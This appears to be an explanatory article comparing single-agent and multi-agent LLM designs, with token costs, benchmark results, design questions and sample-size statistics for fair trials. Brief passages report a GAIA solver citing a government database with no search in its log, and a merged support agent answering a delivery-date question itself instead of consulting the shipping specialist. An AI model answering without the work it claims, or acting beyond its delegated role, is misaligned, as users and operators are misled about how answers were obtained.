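The pipeline, a strict workflow, used the most tokens because each stage reads the question, the tool results and the earlier outputs. Here, context concatenation used slightly more tokens than an orchestrator. Separate agents came close to the pipeline's score with less than a third of its tokens.

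The differences in quality are much less certain than the differences in cost. Five structures make ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive, so the threshold for each pair was set at 0.5%. The smallest p-value in the standard tests was 7.5%, which misses even the 5% level. A second method, which repeatedly resampled the markets, gave some evidence that requiring agreement is worse than three of the other structures, but this was also not significant after correcting for the number of pairs.

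Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take about 500 markets to determine whether requiring agreement does harm, and roughly 2,000 or more to detect a difference between the pipeline and the orchestrator. On the markets that every structure completed, the orchestrator and the separate agents were practically tied.

The task also gave coordination little chance to help. Every agent could see the market price, which alone scored 0.152, better than all five structures. Without web search, the agents had almost nothing to add to it. The study has no single-agent baseline, so it cannot show whether any of the structures improved on one agent working alone. The paper also reports that no structure triggered its safety limit of 12,000 tokens per market, yet every structure's average was above that limit.

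### Right answers lost along the way

Fu and colleagues looked more closely at one ChatEval run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They could compare the first expert's answer with the final answer for 371 of the problems.

| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 314 | 36 |
| Wrong | 6 | 15 |

The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers and lost 36 right ones. Stopping after the first expert would have given 350 right answers instead of 320 and saved most of the tokens.

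At least one of the 36 losses arose after the discussion, when ChatEval extracted a result from it, rather than from agents talking one another out of the right answer. The problem was to count the fruit left after someone ate two pieces from 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges. The first and last experts to respond both correctly answered 12, but the final output was 10. Engineers could catch this kind of error with a line of code that flags any final answer that none of the agents gave. Fu and colleagues do not say how many of the losses were of this kind.

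In the prediction markets, some good forecasts did disappear during discussion. One market was on whether the actress Renate Reinsve would receive a Best Actress nomination, which she did. The market price implied a probability of 87%, and four structures gave between 83% and 87%, but the agents that had to agree settled on 35%. The debate in which an agent dropped a correct minority view, about the price of crude oil, ended at 12%, while the separate agents averaged 58%. That event also happened. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov picked these cases because the structures disagreed so strongly, so they do not show how common the problem is. The cause may resemble that of the hidden-profile failures, in which agents gave too much weight to apparent agreement.

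### Agents that write to one another

Fu and colleagues also tested a team in Claude Code, using GPT-4.1. A lead agent created a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer, which then messaged one another. The team solved 110 of the 165 GAIA tasks (66.67%) and used an average of 52,985 tokens per task, or about 79,000 per completed task. That is a ninth of Jarvis's token use.

This result is weaker evidence for messaging than it looks, and Fu and colleagues rightly treat it as a separate case study. Claude Code has its own tools, limits and way of batching tasks, so the messages are only one of many differences. The roles also formed a fixed sequence, with messages passing from planner to solver to verifier to writer.

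It is also odd that the team solved more of the hardest tasks (69%) than of the easiest (60%), while Jarvis's score fell from 66% on the easiest to 19% on the hardest. On the question about crocodiles in Florida, which Anemoi had failed, the solver gave the correct number and cited a government database, but the log contains no search before the answer. The surviving records contain only three web searches. GPT-4.1 may have learned some of GAIA's public answers in training, but the records are too incomplete to settle this.

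In a more controlled setting, *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared answering search questions with and without delegation, including questions about events after the orchestrator's training data ended. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy. When the orchestrator lacked information about the subject, delegation could make the answers substantially worse, while the same model did much better when it used the search tools directly. Some of the orchestrators' queries distorted the question, and some information got lost between agents. These findings are directly relevant to systems like CORAL's, because an orchestrator that cannot search has to describe the information required to an agent that can.

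### Large groups with a shared forum

Anthropic tested a much looser form of messaging. It gave 45 agents identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could post on a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned separate agents to particular sections of the code.

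With Claude Mythos Preview, the forum group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 102,000 per flaw), and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 310,000 per flaw). However, roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories where the separate agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods found a comparable number of flaws per token.

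The group could therefore have done better because its agents were free to search anywhere rather than because they could message each other. Anthropic did not test separate agents with the same freedom, which would have distinguished these explanations. The agents on the forum built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, so messages may have contributed something. The group and the separate agents found only 12 flaws in common, and the separate agents found nine that the group missed, which is a good reason to use both methods when missing a flaw could do serious harm.

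Building software is harder to share among agents than searching for flaws, because in a search one agent's oversight does not damage another's work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, again with a forum and a shared code repository. It counted how many proposed changes the agents merged into the main version of the game, and how much they contributed to one another's files.

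With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of merged changes fell steeply as the groups grew. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 and 980 proposals respectively but closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined frequent merging with substantial work on shared files. Merging measures coordination, not quality, and the games were poor with every model.

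Anthropic also tried assigning team roles in the prompt and naming one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference. The agents could interpret these instructions for themselves, so the result does not rule out a benefit from a workflow that enforces an order of steps in code.

A workflow could help at the start of such a project by giving each agent a different job. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 copies of the same model started at the same time, and 18 created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". Identical agents in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so a group can duplicate work before any of them has read the forum.

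Large teams still cost more when roles are fixed. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) ran a software workflow with fixed roles and between 1 and 32 agents. Average token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but total token use, which the operator pays for, rose with every increase in team size.

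## Choosing a design and testing the choice

Teams of agents did well on financial analysis and badly on crafting in Minecraft, so the right design depends on the task. A developer can start with the simplest design and add agents or messages only where the logs show a problem that the addition could solve.

### Start with one agent

The first step is to run the single-agent baseline on a sample of real tasks. Its logs show which tasks already succeed, what they cost and how the others fail. Anthropic has seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems and then find that a single agent with better prompts worked equally well.

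Developers should improve the single agent before comparing it with a team. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhang (2026) had agents build a whole program from a specification. On randomly drawn tasks, parallel subagents raised the hidden-test pass rate by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. They helped more on hard tasks, but with GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent recovered most of that gain after Zhang added one sentence telling it to try out a working reference program first. In long runs, a single agent also made faster early progress if it periodically restarted with an empty conversation.

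Another alternative to a team is to pay for more reasoning. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested two models on building 50 web applications, both alone and as the leader of a team, at two reasoning settings. The score is the average share of an application's interface tests that pass.

| Setup | GPT 6 Sol: score | Cost per app | Claude Opus 5.5: score | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
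| One agent, medium effort | 77.6% | $1.22 | 91.5% | $4.08 |
| Team, medium effort | 84.9% | $3.07 | 91.2% | $9.10 |
| One agent, maximum effort | 89.0% | $4.82 | 89.8% | $23.77 |
| Team, maximum effort | 90.4% | $8.54 | 93.2% | $122 |

Replacing one Sol agent at medium effort with a team costs about 25 cents per additional point, while raising the single agent to maximum effort costs about 32 cents. Maximum effort reaches a higher score but takes three times as long as the medium-effort team, so the team might still suit someone who needs results quickly. With Opus, neither change made a statistically significant difference.

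If the improved agent still fails, the logs may show why. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) gives three cases for using subagents: when results get measurably worse as the context fills up, when several tasks can run in parallel with fresh contexts, and when the agent picks the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions. If the agent has too many tools, a search function may be a cheaper fix than subagents. Anthropic offers one that loads tool descriptions only when the agent needs them, and says it can cut token use by up to 85%.

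### Four questions about the task

If the engineers know the steps beforehand, code should run them, which uses no tokens for routing and lets engineers test each step separately. If they don't, a model should choose the next step. Anthropic recommends an orchestrator with subagents when the sequence is known, but it is comparing that design with a message bus, not with a workflow. Its sample code for a research system follows a fixed sequence in which a lead agent splits the question, a program runs all the subagents at once, and the lead agent combines their findings.

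If workers can finish their subtasks independently, separate agents can run at the same time and a program can join their results. Anthropic advises dividing work by the context each part requires instead of by job title. One agent can study Asian markets while another studies European ones, but the agent that writes a software feature should also write its tests, because it already knows why the code was written that way. If the subtasks constantly affect one another, one agent should usually do them all.

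If code can recognise a bad result, a workflow with a check after each step is a strong choice, since it can redo only the step that failed. Otherwise a model or a person has to check the result. Anthropic suggests giving a checking model specific instructions, such as to run every test and to try inputs that should fail. This works only if judging the result is easier than producing it. When nobody can state the criteria in advance, an orchestrator that compares each result with the user's request becomes more useful.

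If workers don't need each other's findings while they work, messages between them only add cost. If workers need findings occasionally, an orchestrator can pass them on. If they need them constantly, Anthropic suggests a shared store that every agent can read and write. This avoids a bottleneck at the orchestrator, but two agents may follow the same lead without realising it.

The answers can pull in different directions, and a mixed design is often the result. Two invented cases show how.

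| Question | Processing invoices | Open research question |
|---|---|---|
| Steps known beforehand? | Yes | Only the first few |
| Independent subtasks? | Yes, each invoice is separate | Partly |
| Can code recognise a bad result? | Usually | Rarely |
| Do workers need each other's findings? | No | Often |
| Starting point for the design | Workflow | One agent, then an orchestrator with workers |

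### Processing invoices

A company wants to pay its suppliers' invoices automatically. It needs a model only to read each invoice and fill in a fixed set of fields. Code then checks that the items and tax add up to the total, that the purchase order exists and that the company has not already paid the invoice. A person approves large amounts, and a program makes the payment.

This fails when an invoice has no order number. The workflow can send such cases to an agent that searches the company's orders and its emails with the supplier. The agent proposes an order and gives its evidence, and the invoice must then pass the same checks as any other. The agent has no access to the payment tool, so a mistake in its search cannot directly trigger a payment.

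Suppose reading an invoice takes 3,000 tokens, the agent's search takes 60,000, and one invoice in ten needs the search. The average is

3,000 + 0.1 × 60,000 = 9,000 tokens

Giving every invoice to the agent would take 63,000, seven times as many. *Building an internal agent* describes arriving at a similar mixture, repeatedly finding more natural alternatives to subagents before eventually using them to support workflows that code controls.

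### Answering an open research question

Suppose someone asks why a promising type of battery never reached the market. The explanation might be in scientific papers, patents, court records or old news reports, and each discovery affects where to look next. A single agent should try first, because everything it finds is already in the context it uses to plan the next search.

An orchestrator can have separate workers search papers, patents, industry reports and news if its context fills up or it searches some of these sources too little. The workers don't need to exchange messages in the first round. After reading their reports, the orchestrator might have the patent worker look up a researcher whom the literature worker found. The orchestrator should also be able to search directly, since delegation can make answers much worse when the orchestrator has little information about the subject.

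The orchestrator can call a fixed workflow as a tool for the parts of this work that are the same every time. To check a citation, for instance, a program opens the page and looks for the quotation, and a model compares the surrounding passage with the claim. The tool returns "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". The orchestrator decides when to use the tool but cannot skip any of its steps, and it adds only the short verdict to its history instead of a whole web page. Code can also block the final report until every citation has passed. These checks wouldn't reveal that the agents had missed the most important source, so a person who knows the field should still read the report.

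### Should several agents become one?

In April 2026 Anthropic recommended starting with an orchestrator and subagents for most uses, saying that this design handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination overhead. In October it published advice on merging subagents back into the main agent. The April article was for developers who had already decided that they needed several agents, so the two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to.

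The October article favours a single agent with skills. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with tools, that the agent loads when a task needs it. In Anthropic's comparisons at several large companies, this design frequently gave better results than either subagents or one very long prompt, often at lower cost. Many of the companies had given each department its own subagent. One company's customer-facing agent had about a dozen specialist subagents, which made it slow and its tone hard to keep consistent.

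Anthropic still uses subagents in its own research system, and the companies its article describes are a selected group. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, points out that the article doesn't name these companies and also promotes Anthropic's own migration tools. Cornelißen also recounts one of the article's examples, in which merging agents made a customer-support agent faster, but it began to answer a question about a delivery date itself instead of checking with the shipping specialist.

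Neubig, one of the developers of OpenHands, made an older argument for single agents in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, written when GPT-4o was current. His example is a programming team in which one agent locates faults and another verifies the repair. The verifier can't search for a file because only the fault-finding agent has the search tool. Neubig proposed giving one agent all the tools and either joining the prompts or retrieving the relevant ones, which is close to how skills work now.

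Sierra, a company that builds agents for businesses, made a similar change internally. It had separate agents for customer service, data analysis, engineering and sales, according to *猛蹬了几万行代码之后，我发现多角色Agent 和超长任务可能是两大坑* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Employees had to work out which agent to ask, and tasks that crossed departments lost their context. Sierra replaced the separate agents with one, though different systems and models still operate behind it.

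Neubig would keep separate agents where one has privileged information or where they act for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested the second case by simulating groups of users who shared something, such as a budget or a food order. But in all four environments, the group did worse when each user had an agent than when one agent served everyone. One effective fix was a rule in code that prevented agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages. This corrected more failed orders than running the task again.

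### When skills can replace agents

Li examined the merger more formally, by rewriting each agent's role as a skill. A solver and a verifier, for example, become two labelled parts of a single model response. Li argues that one agent can exactly reproduce a team's behaviour only if the agents' exchanges can run one after another without losing information, all the agents read the same history, and all use the same model. These conditions can hold for a pipeline or a writer with a critic, but not for a debate between opponents or a set of independent attempts from which the system picks the best.

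These conditions are stricter than most developers need. CORAL's system with weaker workers does not meet them because it uses two models, but a single agent could still answer more questions correctly than that system without behaving the same way.

Li then compared three small teams with their single-agent versions, using GPT-4o-mini throughout.

| Benchmark | Team | One agent with skills | Reduction in tokens |
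|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 94% | 92% | 56.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 100% | 100% | 46.5% |
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 84% | 88% | 58.4% |

The token savings are large, but the HumanEval score measures only whether the program has valid syntax, not whether it works. Each agent also had just three or four skills and used them all in one response, so no agent had to choose among many skills.

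Li tested that choice separately, with libraries of 5 to 200 skills. The share of correct choices roughly followed

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ was 91.8. The fitted curve gives an accuracy of about 90% with 20 skills, 72% with 50 and 20% with 200.

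Similar descriptions caused much of the loss in accuracy. The two models Li tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, always chose correctly among 20 clearly different skills. When the 20 skills were similar pairs, such as calculating a sum and calculating an average, accuracy fell by 18 to 30%. Longer instructions made little difference to accuracy. Li therefore recommends specific descriptions ("compute rolling 7-day average" instead of "process data") and, for large libraries, choosing a category before choosing a skill.

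Both models are old, so current models may cope with far larger libraries. They may also need less structure in general. In *Freehand*, Luo (2026) tested a program that gives a model a command line, control of its own memory and a meter, and leaves the other decisions to the model. With frontier models, it outscored the developers' own agent programs in all 11 settings, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. With lower-tier models, the developers' programs scored higher. Luo did not compare one agent with several, but Zhang found a similar trend for subagents, whose advantage shrank between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol because the newer model checked more of its own work. A design that was worth its cost last year may need retesting when the model changes.

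### What to keep equal in a trial

A fair trial gives each design the same tasks, models, tools and information, and the same limits on time and rounds. If many runs of one design reach a limit, the developer should report that and repeat some of them with a higher limit. A shared framework, like the one Fu and colleagues built, makes a fair trial easier because it loads tasks, formats answers and counts tokens in the same way for every design.

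For every model call, the log should record which agent made it, its purpose, and the number of input, cached input and output tokens. The developer can then see where the extra cost comes from. In Vals AI's maximum-effort runs with Opus, the subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. The developer can also compare the designs by success rate and cost per completed task.

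Testing designs under the same conditions doesn't show which feature of a design caused a gain. Vals AI used the same applications, task prompt and grader for every setup, but it also told the team leaders to verify the finished result. Given the effect of Zhang's single sentence about checking, some of the Sol team's gain might have come from that instruction rather than the extra agents.

Messaging, checking and repair can each have two versions:

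| Feature | Simpler version | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on results | A program joins them | An orchestrator writes a message |
| Checking | None | The same checking agent after each subtask |
| Repair | Start the whole task again | Redo the failed subtask |

Combining them gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 designs. The effect of messaging is the average success rate of the four designs with it minus the average of the four without it. Testing all eight also shows whether one feature's effect depends on the others. For instance, a better repair policy can't help much if the system rarely detects failures.

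A cheaper trial adds one feature at a time, beginning with the check, then the smaller repair, then the orchestrator. It shows whether messaging adds anything once the simpler improvements are in place. It cannot completely separate the effect of messaging from that of checking, because an orchestrator reads the results it passes on and may notice errors that the checking agent missed.

### How many tasks a trial needs

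Anthropic suggests beginning with about ten example tasks whose good answers are known, according to Cornelißen. It also recommends merging one subagent at a time and looking at which individual tasks change between success and failure. Ten examples can reveal a broken step, but they are far too few to compare success rates. If a design succeeds on 60% of tasks, its score on ten has a standard error of

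√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 15 percentage points

Suppose the true success rates are 55% and 63%, close to the scores of OWL and CORAL's system with weaker workers. If each design attempts its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks per design is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 is again the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power. This gives

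n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2331) / 0.08² ≈ 590

With 165 tasks per design, the size of GAIA's validation set, the chance of detecting the difference is about 32%. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 55% versus 59%, would take about 2,400 tasks per design.

Giving both designs the same tasks usually reduces the number, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference between the scores. Let each task count as +1 if only the new design solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is d, the difference in success rates. Their variance is s − d², where s is the share of tasks that exactly one design solves. The required number of tasks is then

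n = 7.84 × (s − d²) / d²

| Share of tasks that exactly one design solves | Tasks needed to detect 55% against 63% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 115 |
| 20% | 240 |
| 30% | 360 |
| 40% | 480 |
| 48.7% | 590 |

The last row gives the proportion of tasks on which exactly one design would succeed if the two designs' results were independent: 0.55 × 0.37 + 0.45 × 0.63 = 0.487. Pairing would require more tasks only if one design tended to succeed where the other failed. In the comparison of Anemoi with OWL, 35 of the 165 tasks (21%) were solved by only one of the two systems. At that rate, about 250 tasks would be enough, and 165 would give a 62% chance of detecting the difference.

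Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck on each task and can expose intermittent faults. In one of Anthropic's examples, a regression appeared in only one of two runs. If a developer runs 100 tasks five times each, they should average the five results for each task before comparing the designs. Treating the runs as 500 separate tasks would make the result look more certain than it is. The tasks in the final trial should also be different from the ones the developer used to improve the prompts.

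A trial may still be inconclusive. In Vals AI's test, the Opus team at maximum effort scored 3.4 points higher than the single agent, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to +8.3. Because the team cost $122 per application and the single agent $23.77, the single agent is the better default until a larger trial shows a gain worth the extra cost.
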